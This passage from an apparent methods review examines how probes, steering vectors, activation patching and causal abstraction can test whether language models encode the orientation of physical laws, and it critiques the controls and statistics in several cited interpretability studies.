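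They used distributed alignment search to find causal features. This method looks for a subspace, or small set of directions, in the model's hidden states. Copying only that part of a hidden state from one prompt into another should change the answer in the way a hypothesis about the task predicts. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies that part from a new prompt into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the answers change as they should, the model probably processed the new prompt in its usual way, so the method predicts that the model will answer it correctly.

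Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The scores measure how often a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one, with 0.5 as chance. In the price task, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 under the original conditions and 0.627 after the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856, so choosing a method by its original score would have favored the last-token probe, which did worse after the change.

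The headline comparison changes both the method and the features. A fairer one uses the same type of probe throughout and changes only which part of the hidden states it reads. In the six tests on sentences, prices and facts, probes on causal features scored about 0.11 higher on average than probes on the last token. In the other four, on exam questions and instructions, the scores were nearly identical, perhaps because the causal features were at the last token anyway. So causal features helped, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

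Using causal features did not guarantee a high score. Value probing, another method that Huang and colleagues built on such features, scored only 0.603 on recalling facts, even under the original conditions. All ten tests also kept the task the same and changed only its presentation. For a materials question, that is like rewriting a prompt about grain size in another language, which is a much smaller change than moving from grain size to diffusion.

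### Subspaces shared between contexts

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, came closer to testing transfer between different kinds of content. They gave three small models texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a different context: "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other texts replaced the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. They used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controlled which colour the model gave in one type of context, then applied it unchanged to the other types.

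They report the result as a transfer index:

index = (transfer rate − random rate) / (original rate − random rate)

Each rate is the share of prompts in which the intervention switches the answer. The random rate is for a random subspace of the same size, and the original rate is for the fitted subspace in the context used to fit it. For example, if intervening on a random subspace switches 35% of answers, and intervening on the fitted one switches 100% in the original context and 83% in others, the index is about 0.74.

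| Model | Average index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 |

Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. All three models' averages meet this threshold, but only Pythia's exceeds it comfortably, and the other two models each had at least one run below it. Subspaces fitted on the past also switched 81% to 90% of answers about the future, a context the main experiment did not use.

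Single directions were much less consistent across types. The average difference between reality and another context pointed in a somewhat different direction for each type, with cosines between types of about 0.3 in Qwen and Pythia and 0.46 in Falcon. Probes fitted on one type scored only about 0.60 on the others in Qwen and Pythia. If the same is true of physical laws, a frozen one-dimensional probe could fail on a new mechanism even if the mechanisms share a subspace of a few dimensions.

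But a shared subspace does not imply a shared code. Suppose a researcher finds a subspace using diffusion prompts, then uses it to swap part of the hidden state between two prompts about grains. The swap could reverse the answer even if "inverse" pointed in opposite directions for diffusion and grains, because both hidden states would follow the grain code. Reading the sign for grains with a frozen diffusion probe, or copying that part of the hidden state from a diffusion prompt into a grain prompt, would reveal the difference. The transfer tests also used colours stated outright in the text, so the models had to track the text but did not have to apply a law.

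Changing only the wording of a question can lower a model's accuracy. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) replaced the variable names in questions about cause and effect with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂, which left the causal structure and the right answer unchanged. On one set of 200 questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 84.5% to 50.5%.

The information may not have been lost. On another set of questions, Yu copied the hidden state just before the answer from the original version into the placeholder version. In 97% of cases, the model then gave the same answer it had given to the original version, compared with 68.5% when the hidden state came from an unrelated question. But Yu could not find a single correction that worked for every question. Adding the average difference between the two versions to the hidden states had no effect, and more complicated linear corrections lowered accuracy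 on the placeholder version from 54% to 48%.

Yu's probes identified the original variable names, so they provide no evidence of a shared code for causal direction. But the experiment shows why a probe's failure on a new mechanism is hard to interpret, since a new mechanism always brings new words. Before attributing the failure to the new physics, the researcher should test the frozen probe on familiar mechanisms with unfamiliar names, for example by calling grain size X₁ and yield strength X₂ and supplying the law that connects them. If the probe fails on these too, the unfamiliar words alone may explain its failure on diffusion or thermal expansion.

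## Altering hidden states to test whether the model uses the law

A probe that works on new mechanisms shows that the hidden states contain the law's orientation in a shared form, but the model could still be answering without using it. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to alter the hidden state and check whether the answer changes as the law predicts. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, and patching replaces the hidden state with one from another prompt.

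Both methods need a measure of how much the model's answer changes. A convenient one is the margin, M = log p(up) − log p(down), where p(up) and p(down) are the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. If they are 75% and 25%, the margin is log 3, or about 1.1. If they are equal, it is zero.

### Pushing the answer with a vector

The effect of adding a vector v with strength α to the hidden state h, at a chosen layer and token, is the resulting change in the margin:

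S(α) = M(h + αv) − M(h).

The margin is a fairer measure of steering's effect than the probability. If steering adds 0.6 to the margin, the probability of "up" rises by about 15 points when it starts at 50%, but by only about 2 when it starts at 95%.

When α is small, S(α) is roughly α(g · v), where g lists how strongly the margin responds to each number in h. Changing the sign of α then reverses the effect, so almost any vector that makes "up" more likely when added makes it less likely when subtracted. Showing that a vector can steer the answer in both directions therefore adds little to showing that it can steer it in one.

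The most common control is to steer with random vectors of the same length as v. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, so it has roughly a fiftieth of the effect of the best possible vector. A vector that has nothing to do with laws can therefore easily outperform random ones. A harder control uses vectors that affect the model but have the wrong meaning, such as one for the stated change, or an "orientation" vector computed after shuffling the labels of the laws.

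*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a similar control, in which 19 language models were steered along Jacobian-lens vectors, each corresponding to one word. In 18 of the models, steering about halfway through the network moved the chosen word to the top of the candidate list for 92–100% of the words. Steering also moved the other words, and the overlap between their vectors and the steered word's vector predicted these shifts with an average rank correlation of 0.70. With the words shuffled, the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.04.

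That is good evidence that word vectors have their intended effect, but it also shows how steering could produce answers that only look like physical reasoning. The vectors for "stronger" and "higher" probably overlap, so adding the "stronger" vector could push the answer to a question about yield strength towards "higher", regardless of how the grains are described in the prompt.

In the remaining model, Qwen3-8B, steering promoted the chosen word in 52% of cases at 53% of the network's depth and in 98.7% at 73%, which is a reason to test several layers. In an experiment on laws, a vector that works only in the last few layers is probably acting on the answer word. An effect in earlier layers is more consistent with the model combining a law with a stated change.

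Steering can also damage the model. If the damage pulls its answers towards 50/50, the probability of the physically right outcome falls when the model had answered correctly at 95%, and rises when it had answered incorrectly, without any change in how the model treats the law. The researcher should therefore ask the steered model some unrelated questions, such as which metal is liquid at room temperature, and check that "up" and "down" together still receive most of the probability on the original questions.

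Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors, which summarise a task from worked examples, on 4,032 pairs of prompt templates across 12 tasks and six models. Nadaf expected steering with these vectors to fail where the direct readout could not decode the correct answer, but found that it could succeed even when the readout failed at every layer. So steering might still work for a law that is missing from the readout's word lists.

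### Twelve matched cases

Buehler reports that in all 12 matched cases, interventions in both directions shifted the answer probabilities as intended, towards or away from the physically correct outcome. If each case had an even chance of shifting the intended way, all 12 would do so about once in 4,096 attempts. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 76% to 100%.

These odds assume that he fixed the sign of each vector before seeing its effect. If he had chosen whichever sign worked in each case, 12 out of 12 would have been almost certain. The test would also have been easy if he had always steered towards the right answer. Success would then confirm that the model has usable directions for "higher" and "lower", which the results on word vectors already lead us to expect.

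If a vector carries orientation, using it to push the model towards "direct" should make "up" more likely when the input rises and "down" more likely when it falls, because the model still has to combine the law with the stated change. A vector for the answer "up", by contrast, would make "up" more likely in both prompts. The experiment would be most convincing if one fixed vector were applied to all 12 cases, with both directions of input, and its effect on the answer reversed with the stated change.

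Buehler doesn't say in his abstract how he chose the vectors or how far the probabilities moved. A shift from 60% to 61% would count towards the 12 as much as one from 60% to 95%, and neither would change the model's preferred answer. The result therefore supports the claim that some internal representations influence answers to engineering questions, but gives little indication of how strongly they do so or whether they represent laws.

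It also concerns a single model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier work on steering for mostly reporting results on a few models. Researchers have steered quite different kinds of network, including a foundation model for physics in *Physics Steering* (Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025), but success on one network doesn't establish that the same vector, or even the same method, will work on another.

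### Copying a state from another prompt

In a patching experiment, the prompt that supplies the hidden state is the donor and the prompt that receives it is the recipient. The effect is the difference between the recipient's patched and clean margins:

I = M_patched − M_clean.

If the recipient's answer goes from 75% "up" to 75% "down", I is −1.1 − 1.1 = −2.2.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to trace information through a network. At each layer, it patches either the token where a value appears in the prompt or the token where the model gives its answer, and looks for the depth at which the influence shifts from the first to the second. The same procedure would work for a law stated in the prompt. Patching should have the most effect at the words that state the law in early layers and at the answer token in later layers.

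Patching the words that differ between the two prompts is uninformative in the earliest layers. If the donor prompt contains "decreases" where the recipient contains "increases", copying the state at that token before the first layer is the same as editing the prompt. To study a representation of the law, the researcher should patch a later token that is identical in both prompts, such as the question mark, because any difference between the two states at that token must come from what the model computed from the earlier text.

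Unrelated donors matter as a control because a patched model can give the expected answer without using the law. In Yu's experiment with placeholder names, the patched model often gave the expected answer even when the state came from an unrelated question. For physical laws, it would help to use several kinds of unrelated donor. A prompt about the capital of a country tests whether any foreign state disrupts the answer. A prompt about ticket prices and sales tests whether the patch carries a general signal for "decrease" that isn't specific to materials.

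The researcher can also add a random vector with the same length as the difference between the donor and recipient states. If this moves the margin by as much as the real patch, the size of the disturbance matters more than its content. The checks for damage to other abilities apply here too.

### Outcome, orientation or stated change

Even a strong, well-controlled effect doesn't show what information the patch carried. A recipient about a steel bar that warms and lengthens, for instance, has a direct law, a rising input and the answer "up". The patch could carry the donor's physical outcome, the orientation of the donor's law or the donor's stated change, and each possibility leads to different predictions.

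If the patch carries the outcome, the recipient should take over the donor's answer. If it carries the orientation, the model should apply the donor's law to the recipient's own rising input. If it carries the stated change, the model should apply the recipient's own direct law to the donor's input. Three donors are enough to tell these apart:

- One donor differs only in the law. An example is a prompt about grains that grow, where the input rises but the strength falls.
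- One differs only in the stated change. An example is a prompt about diffusion in a cooling solid, where the law is direct but the input falls.
- One differs in both. An example is a prompt about grains that shrink, where the input falls and the strength rises.

| Donor differs in | If the patch carries the outcome | If it carries the orientation | If it carries the stated change |
|---|---|---|---|
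| Law only | down | down | up |
| Stated change only | down | up | down |
| Both | up | down | down |

In the last row, the donor and recipient both answer "up", but a patch that carries the orientation changes the answer to "down", because the bar is still warming but the model now treats the law as inverse. A patch that carried only the answer would leave it at "up". A patch that carried the stated change would also produce "down", so this donor alone cannot distinguish the orientation from the stated change. Any two of the columns agree on exactly one donor, and a study that used only that donor could not tell them apart.

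Only the orientation column shows a law that transfers. The pattern in the outcome column could come from a general "down" signal that the model uses for any question about direction, and the pattern in the stated-change column could come from a number comparison. In the orientation column, the model multiplies the law from one prompt by the input from another, as it would if it held the law separately from the particular case. Since the grain prompts concern a different mechanism from the steel bar, that pattern would also be direct evidence of a shared code.

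A second recipient, in which the steel bar cools, makes the test stricter. Its original answer is "down", and a patch that carries the orientation of an inverse law should turn it to "up". The same donor state would change the two recipients' answers in opposite directions, depending on whether their inputs rise or fall. A patch that merely favours "down" would fail this test. If "no change" is an available answer, neutral donors add a further check, because they should produce that answer in both recipients.

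Copying a whole hidden state will often produce the outcome column even if the model keeps the law separate. The donor's state may contain both the orientation and the stated change, and if both carry over to the recipient, their product is the donor's outcome. To isolate the orientation, the researcher has to copy only part of the state, such as the coordinate along the probe's axis, or copy the state at a token where the model has processed the law but not yet the numbers.

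### What Buehler's patches probably carried

Buehler reports that "counterfactual state patches" transferred opposing decision signals across mechanisms and answer formats. If a patch from a donor prompt with the answer options A and B can influence the model's answer to a recipient prompt with the options "higher" and "lower", the patch must carry more than the letter the model was about to produce.

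He doesn't identify the donors in his abstract, and the interpretation depends on them. The word "counterfactual" suggests that they were matched prompts of the kind he used to study state changes, which differ only in the direction of the input. Both donors in such a pair have the same law, so if the patches carried only the law's orientation, both would push a given recipient the same way. Opposing signals from such a pair would therefore be evidence that the patches carried the outcome or the stated change instead.

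Recipients with the opposite kind of law could show whether a patch carries the outcome or the stated change. Suppose both donors come from diffusion, where the law is direct, and the recipient is about grain size and strength, where it is inverse. A patch from the donor with the rising temperature should turn the answer to "up" if it carries the outcome and to "down" if it carries the stated change. If Buehler's donors differed in their laws instead, the opposing signals would rule out the stated change, but the patch could still carry either the outcome or the law's orientation.

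The outcome seems the most likely candidate, and his phrase "decision signals" fits it. This would still be interesting, because it would mean that the model reduces questions about different mechanisms to a common form before it answers them, and that later layers act on that form. But the shared representation would be of conclusions, and the model could still use separate steps for each mechanism to get from the law to the conclusion.

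### Matching a network to an algorithm

The three-hypothesis test is an example of a more general method called causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does, assigns each of its variables to some part of the hidden states, and checks whether interventions on the variables and on the corresponding hidden states have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues developed a mathematical framework for this method and present it as a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to how the network actually works.

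For directional laws, the algorithm could read the stated change s and the orientation o, then return y = o × s. An interchange intervention on o sets it to its value in the donor and leaves s unchanged. The researcher makes the corresponding patch in the network and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two answers match.

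With equal numbers of the three donors, a patch that always carries the orientation scores 100% as a match for o. Patches that always carry the outcome or the stated change each score 33%, because each agrees with the orientation on one donor in three. A patch that does nothing also scores 33%, since it leaves every answer at "up". If the researcher used only donors with a different law, a patch that carried the outcome would also score 100%, so accuracy could not distinguish it from a patch that carried the orientation.

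Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used this approach in an early study of a large model, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). They asked Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions, whether a price fell between two bounds. They found that its hidden states matched an algorithm with two true-or-false variables, one for each bound, and that the match survived changes to the inputs and instructions.

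For example, if the bounds are $2 and $8 and the recipient's price is $5, the answer is "yes". A donor with a price of $9 has the answer "no", but its price is still above the lower bound. Copying only the variable for the lower bound should therefore leave the answer at "yes", whereas copying the donor's answer would change it to "no". The study is a useful precedent because it tested one internal variable across many prompts, but that variable was a number comparison, which an experiment on physical laws has to rule out.

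### Directions that matter only when patched

Copying part of a hidden state is more precise than copying all of it, but it can produce effects that never occur when the model runs normally. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, include this among the criticisms of causal abstraction and cite Makelov and colleagues for the risk of "interpretability illusions".

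A hidden state with two numbers can show the problem. The first number records the law's orientation, +1 for direct and −1 for inverse. Later layers read only the second number, which is 0 in every prompt about laws. The recipient's state is (1, 0) and the donor's is (−1, 0). Copying the donor's whole state into the recipient changes only the first number, so the answer stays the same, which shows that the model doesn't use the recorded orientation.

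Now suppose the researcher copies only the coordinate along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. This coordinate is 1/√2 for the recipient and −1/√2 for the donor, so the patch moves the recipient's state by −√2 along v, from (1, 0) to (0, −1). Later layers respond to the second number, which is now −1, so the answer may flip. The coordinate along the diagonal correlates with orientation, and changing it can change the answer, even though orientation has no effect on the answer in ordinary prompts.

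A search for the most effective direction could easily pick such a diagonal. The simplest safeguard is to patch the whole state as well. If the partial patch flips the answer and the full patch does not, the partial patch has probably pushed the model into an unusual state. This check can miss an illusion if the full state changes the answer by another route, so the researcher can also split v into the part that later layers read and the part they do not, and patch each separately. In the example, neither part has any effect alone.

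Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have published counterarguments to some of the criticisms. One possible answer is that part of a direction can have no effect on later layers without the whole direction being an illusion. If the states had been (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the same diagonal would have accurately described how the model stores the orientation, even though later layers read only the second number. The original example is misleading because the second number never varies in ordinary prompts. The researcher can discover this by looking at those prompts, so the objection is a reason to check directions but doesn't rule out partial patching.

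### Maps that do the work themselves

A more fundamental objection is that the researcher may have too much freedom in matching the algorithm to the network. Distributed alignment search normally applies a linear map to the hidden states before it swaps part of them, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions and with arbitrarily flexible maps, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it.

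Roughly, this works because the hidden state still identifies the whole input and some hidden state produces each possible answer. A flexible enough map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would return after the intervention, and output a hidden state that makes the network return it. With a physical law, the map could multiply o by s even if the network never did.

Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. In one task, a small network received four items and had to judge whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. The match to the natural algorithm got much worse in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. Even in networks with random weights, non-linear maps reached an accuracy above 80%.

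They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

This last result gives some support to using linear maps, since a good linear match is evidently harder to get by accident. But Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, given growing evidence that models store some information non-linearly. They also acknowledge that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unseen inputs. In practice, one simple algorithm, which only copied the first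 item, stayed at around 50% even with non-linear maps. They attribute this to the maps they used having too little capacity.

When testing for laws, a researcher can fit the map on some mechanisms and freeze it before testing it on others, which makes memorised answers much less useful. The researcher can also repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If the random copy scores as well as the trained one, the score comes from the map and not from what the model learned. Copying whole hidden states avoids this problem because it needs no map, but it makes the orientation harder to separate from everything else in the state.

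### From an intervention to a counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim more than their interventions can support. They use a ladder of three kinds of claim from the work of Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference. Applied to laws, it looks like this:

- Association: a probe can predict the orientation from the hidden state.
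- Intervention: patching the hidden state changes the answers, on average, over the prompts tested.
- Counterfactual: for this particular prompt, the answer would have been different if the model had represented the law as inverse.

Evidence for one rung does not establish a claim on the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. A typical example was using the word "encodes" to describe patching results. They attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

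Patching shows that a component is sufficient to change an answer, but not that it is necessary for producing one. A model could have one route that multiplies the orientation by the stated change and another that recalls "larger grains, weaker". Patching the first route might flip the answer even if the model normally relies on the second. To test necessity, one would remove the orientation, for example by replacing its coordinate with the average over all laws, and check whether correct answers disappear.

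Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that removal tests miss causes when several are each sufficient. If either of two routes alone gives the right answer, removing only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Removing both together would reveal that they matter, but the researcher has to suspect that the second route exists. Mueller also warns that dependence in networks is generally not transitive, so the wording of a law might affect a hidden state, and that state might affect the answer, without the wording affecting the answer.

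Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about steering. A vector that reliably moves an answer is a useful "control handle", but it may mix several concepts or rely on a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. The evidence that it corresponds to a variable would be stronger if it transferred to new kinds of prompt and its effects combined properly with the model's other computations. Checking whether an orientation vector's effect reverses when the stated change is reversed tests the second of these properties.

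The worry about counterfactuals doesn't apply to the effect of the patch itself, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the patch and see both answers, whereas a patient either took the drug or didn't. But the two runs don't show what would have happened if the model had represented a different *law*, because the patch may have changed other things at the same time. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching a transformer gives the same result as a true counterfactual.

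When the prompt states the law, a researcher can compare patching the law with editing the text. One run uses a prompt stating that strength falls as grain size rises, with the orientation of a direct law patched in from a prompt about diffusion. The other uses no patch and an edited version of the grain prompt, in which strength rises with grain size. If the patch changed only the law, the two runs should give similar margins and, if the model continues, similar explanations. If the patched model answers "up" but then explains that atoms are moving faster through the solid, the patch has carried over information about diffusion along with the law.

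## When answers depart from the physics in the prompt

A prompt can state that yield strength rises with grain size in an imaginary alloy. A model that applies this law should answer that strength is "higher" when the grains grow, although the answer for most real metals is "lower". If the model answers "lower", it may not have represented the stated law, or it may have represented the law and given the textbook answer anyway. The wrong answer alone can't show which happened, but a probe on the hidden states might.

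### Evidence that contradicts common sense

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) took 80 yes-or-no questions about everyday causes and effects from the CLadder benchmark. In these questions, the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted a linear probe on questions that agree with common sense, froze it, and applied it to the 80 that don't. They tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B (the full results list nine models, although the main text counts eight). The probe's accuracy was at least 0.969 on every model, while the accuracy of the models' own answers ranged from 0.350 to 0.525.

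Ding and Zhang conclude that the hidden states contain the answer the evidence supports, but the output reverts to common sense. The output scores fit the second claim poorly. The right answer to every question contradicts common sense, so a model that always followed common sense would score close to zero. A score near 0.5 looks more like guessing or a fixed preference for one word. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, answered "Yes" to all 80 questions and scored 0.475 because "Yes" was right for 47.5% of them.

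Comparing the two kinds of question gives a rough estimate of how much common sense matters. Suppose a model follows the evidence on a share e of questions, follows common sense on a share c, and guesses on the remaining share g. Its expected accuracy is

- e + c + g/2 when the evidence agrees with common sense
- e + g/2 when it doesn't.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.537 on questions where the prompt's physics agrees with common sense and 0.500 on questions where the two conflict. The difference, c, is about 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 15 points. Common sense may have caused some of the errors, but the model did almost as badly when there was no conflict.

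When the question was reworded to ask whether the cause produces the effect, so that "Yes" was always right, the same model scored 0.175, far below chance. On 41% of the questions, it gave more than 97% of the probability to one of the two words. Common sense could explain these results, but so could a general bias against answering "Yes" to this wording. The version of the model without instruction training scored only 0.388 on a similar question even when the evidence agreed with common sense, and 0.312 when the evidence contradicted it, which suggests that such a bias was at least part of the reason.

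The answer format made a much larger difference. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and the reverse arrow, labelled A and B, its accuracy was 0.988. In a follow-up analysis of these answers, A was always the right option, so a preference for A could have raised the accuracy. But when A read "Yes, c causes e", the model chose it only 37.5% of the time, so a preference for the letter can't be the whole explanation. The model could evidently extract some causal information from the prompt that its Yes/No answers didn't reflect.

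### What the probe could be reading

Several controls rule out simple explanations for the probe's accuracy. Ding and Zhang checked two fixed layers, 8 and 16, and the probe still scored at least 0.919 in every model, so its accuracy did not depend on a lucky choice of layer. The direct readout from earlier layers scored only 0.500 to 0.583, so the probe was not just picking up a "Yes" or "No" that had already formed. Probes fitted to random labels averaged 0.64 to 0.69, well below those fitted to the real labels.

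None of these controls addresses the wording of the question. In each matched pair, one prompt asks whether c causes e and the other asks whether e causes c. The probe's task appears to have been to tell these two versions apart. One of its scores, 0.994, matches 159 out of 160 but no whole number out of 80, and the data used to fit it also consisted of 80 forward questions and 80 reversed ones. If that was the probe's task, the headline gap compares two different tasks, because the models had to answer the questions correctly while the probe only had to recognise each question's direction.

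A probe could do that without using the evidence, for example by detecting whether the question names the two variables in the same order as the story. The random-label control can't detect this shortcut because it gives both versions of a question the same label. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is partly confounded with the question's format, and they base their claim on a stricter experiment instead.

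For that experiment, they wrote six families of 24 prompts each. In some, a causes b directly. In others, the two variables share a common cause or merely occur together, or the prompt uses the word "cause" where its own evidence contradicts it. Two families give identical observed frequencies, so only information about an intervention distinguishes a direct cause from a common one. The probe classified every prompt correctly on Qwen2.5-14B.

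This is a much better control for wording, but the model's own answers were also all correct, so there was no longer a gap between probe and output. The probe also read the model's last layer, where it could have been detecting the answer the model was about to give. A generic answer signal could therefore plausibly explain the result of the stricter experiment, though it is unlikely to explain the original one. When Ding and Zhang fitted the probe without either of the matched families, its accuracy on the family with a direct cause fell to 0.083, while the model's answers were still all correct.

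Probes also did worse when the questions were reworded. Those fitted on each of five templates, one of them in Chinese, scored at least 0.95 on their own template but averaged 0.672 on the others. Probes transferred better to a second benchmark, which uses invented words for the variables, scoring 0.844 and 0.913 on its two sets of questions. Those two scores come from layer 24, which Ding and Zhang chose after seeing the results; at layer 16 they were 0.506 and 0.606.

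Even a perfect probe of this kind would not detect law orientation, because swapping c and e changes which variable is the cause, not the sign of the effect. If smoking prevented lung cancer, the causal direction would still be from smoking to cancer. Grain size also affects strength under both the Hall–Petch relation and its reverse, so a probe for causal direction would give the same result for both. A test for law orientation would have to keep the question fixed and change only the stated sign.

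### Erasing, pushing and patching

Ding and Zhang also altered the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 30 pairs of questions that agree with common sense, with cause and effect swapped between the two questions in each pair. For each pair, they compared the model's two next-word probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. Removing the main direction along which the hidden states of such pairs differ reduced the divergence by 96.3%. Removing a direction found the same way from nonsense prompts reduced it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction had almost no effect.

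The fall in divergence is less surprising than it sounds. If two hidden states differ only by a vector d, removing the direction of d makes them identical, whether d represents a causal relation or the order of two words. The effect should be especially strong in the layer that Ding and Zhang used, because it was the model's last, with only the output step after it. The controls show that the direction mattered for these particular pairs, but not what it represented. A smaller divergence between two answers also doesn't necessarily mean that the answers became less accurate.

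Next, they changed only the coordinate along this direction. When they replaced its value in the contradictory questions with the average from the ordinary ones, accuracy went from 0.500 to 0.512. When they set it two standard deviations beyond that average, accuracy was 0.487. With 80 questions, changes this small are well within the noise. They may also have chosen the wrong value for the coordinate. The two averages differed by only about half a standard deviation, and that difference was between kinds of question, not between "Yes" and "No" answers. To test a law this way, a researcher would set the coordinate to its typical value for the opposite orientation.

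Copying the whole hidden state had a larger effect. Ding and Zhang took 42 contradictory questions that the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the state at the last token with one from an ordinary question that it had answered correctly. The model then answered 24 of the 42 correctly, compared with 13 when the replacement states came from random questions.

But only the output step follows the last layer, and it uses only the state at the last token, so the patched model must give the same answer it gave to the donor question. If the donor's correct answer was "Yes", the patch corrects every recipient whose answer should be "Yes" and none whose answer should be "No". The figure of 0.571 therefore mostly measures how often the donor and recipient had the same correct answer. Of the things a patch might carry, discussed earlier (outcome, orientation and stated change), this one could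 only have carried the outcome. Patching a middle layer, where the model still has to combine the evidence with the question, would be more informative.

### Stated facts against remembered ones

In older experiments, models often followed prompts that contradicted what they had learned, though not always for a good reason. A typical prompt in *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) redefines the iPhone as a Google product, then repeats the sentence up to the company's name. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, completed 96% of such prompts with the stated company. Ortu and colleagues traced much of the competition between the stated and true answers to a few attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that separately move information between tokens. Two heads favoured the true answer, mainly by making the stated answer less likely. Multiplying one attention weight in each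 of these heads by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

In a replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in the two models from the original study, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, however, changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question about which company developed the iPhone, GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50% with no change to its heads. This suggests that much of what looked like accepting a new fact was completing a repeated sentence.

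Association between words can have a similar effect without any repetition. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2022), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave five models the counterfactual premise that cats liked vegetables and compared the probabilities of "carrots" and "fish" as their food. GPT-3 gave "carrots" the higher probability in 71.3% of a large set of such items. Li and colleagues then began the second sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer. The share of items in which the hypothetical food was more probable dropped to 28.0% for GPT-3, but only from 53.7% to 51.9% for GPT-2. The word "vegetables" seems to have made "carrots" more likely in GPT-2 whether or not the sentence was about the imaginary world.

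Wu and colleagues also tested models on logic problems whose premises violated common sense and on chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and three other models from 2023 beat chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently did worse than on the familiar ones. These models are several generations old, so their scores are now of historical interest. The ways they failed are still worth testing for, because models could take the same shortcuts when a prompt states a physical law.

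Reversing a textbook law can reveal which of those shortcuts a model uses. A model could apply the stated law, copy the stated verb, apply the textbook law, or compare the numbers in the prompt. The table gives the answer each strategy would produce.

| Stated law | Input | Stated law | Copied verb | Textbook law | Number comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength rises with grain size | rises | higher | higher | lower | higher |
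| Strength rises with grain size | falls | lower | higher | higher | lower |
| Diffusivity falls with temperature | rises | lower | lower | higher | higher |
| Diffusivity falls with temperature | falls | higher | lower | lower | lower |

Applying the textbook law gives the wrong answer in every row, while copying the verb and comparing the numbers each give the right answer in half of them. So 50% accuracy is not evidence that a model relied on what it had learned. A study that used only the first row could not distinguish three of the four strategies from one another.

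The same design would suit a probe, which the researcher could fit on textbook laws and test on reversed ones, with both directions of input. If the probe's output matched the stated orientation while the model's answers matched the textbook column, that would be good evidence for the kind of gap Ding and Zhang describe.

### Numbers that the physics makes irrelevant

A model can also go wrong by using information it should ignore. If a two-kilogram object moves at six metres per second, its kinetic energy is ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 joules, whatever the floor area of the laboratory. We call this a neutral relation between kinetic energy and floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 J in four prompts that gave the floor area as 10, 20, 40 and 80 square metres, but the probability it gave to that answer was almost three times as high at 10 square metres as at 80.

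The example comes from DECOY, the benchmark behind *Confidence Without Cause*. It has 155 families of four physics prompts that differ in a single detail. For most families, a program solves the governing equation and checks that the detail does not appear in the solution. The measure of sensitivity is the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer y*, relative to the first prompt in the family:

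S = max [log p(y* | first prompt) − log p(y* | another prompt)].

An ideal solver would have S = 0. A family counts as sensitive if S is at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families in the main test (50.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32 (22.9%). Both models were sensitive on 25 families. We would expect about 16 if their sensitivities were unrelated, so some problems seem to cause trouble for both models.

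It is unclear how much of this comes from physics. Because S takes the largest of three falls, random variation between prompts tends to make it positive. If the log-probabilities of the four prompts varied independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.6, S would average about 0.5. Changing a non-numerical detail, such as the colour of the laboratory floor, would help show how much variation any small edit causes.

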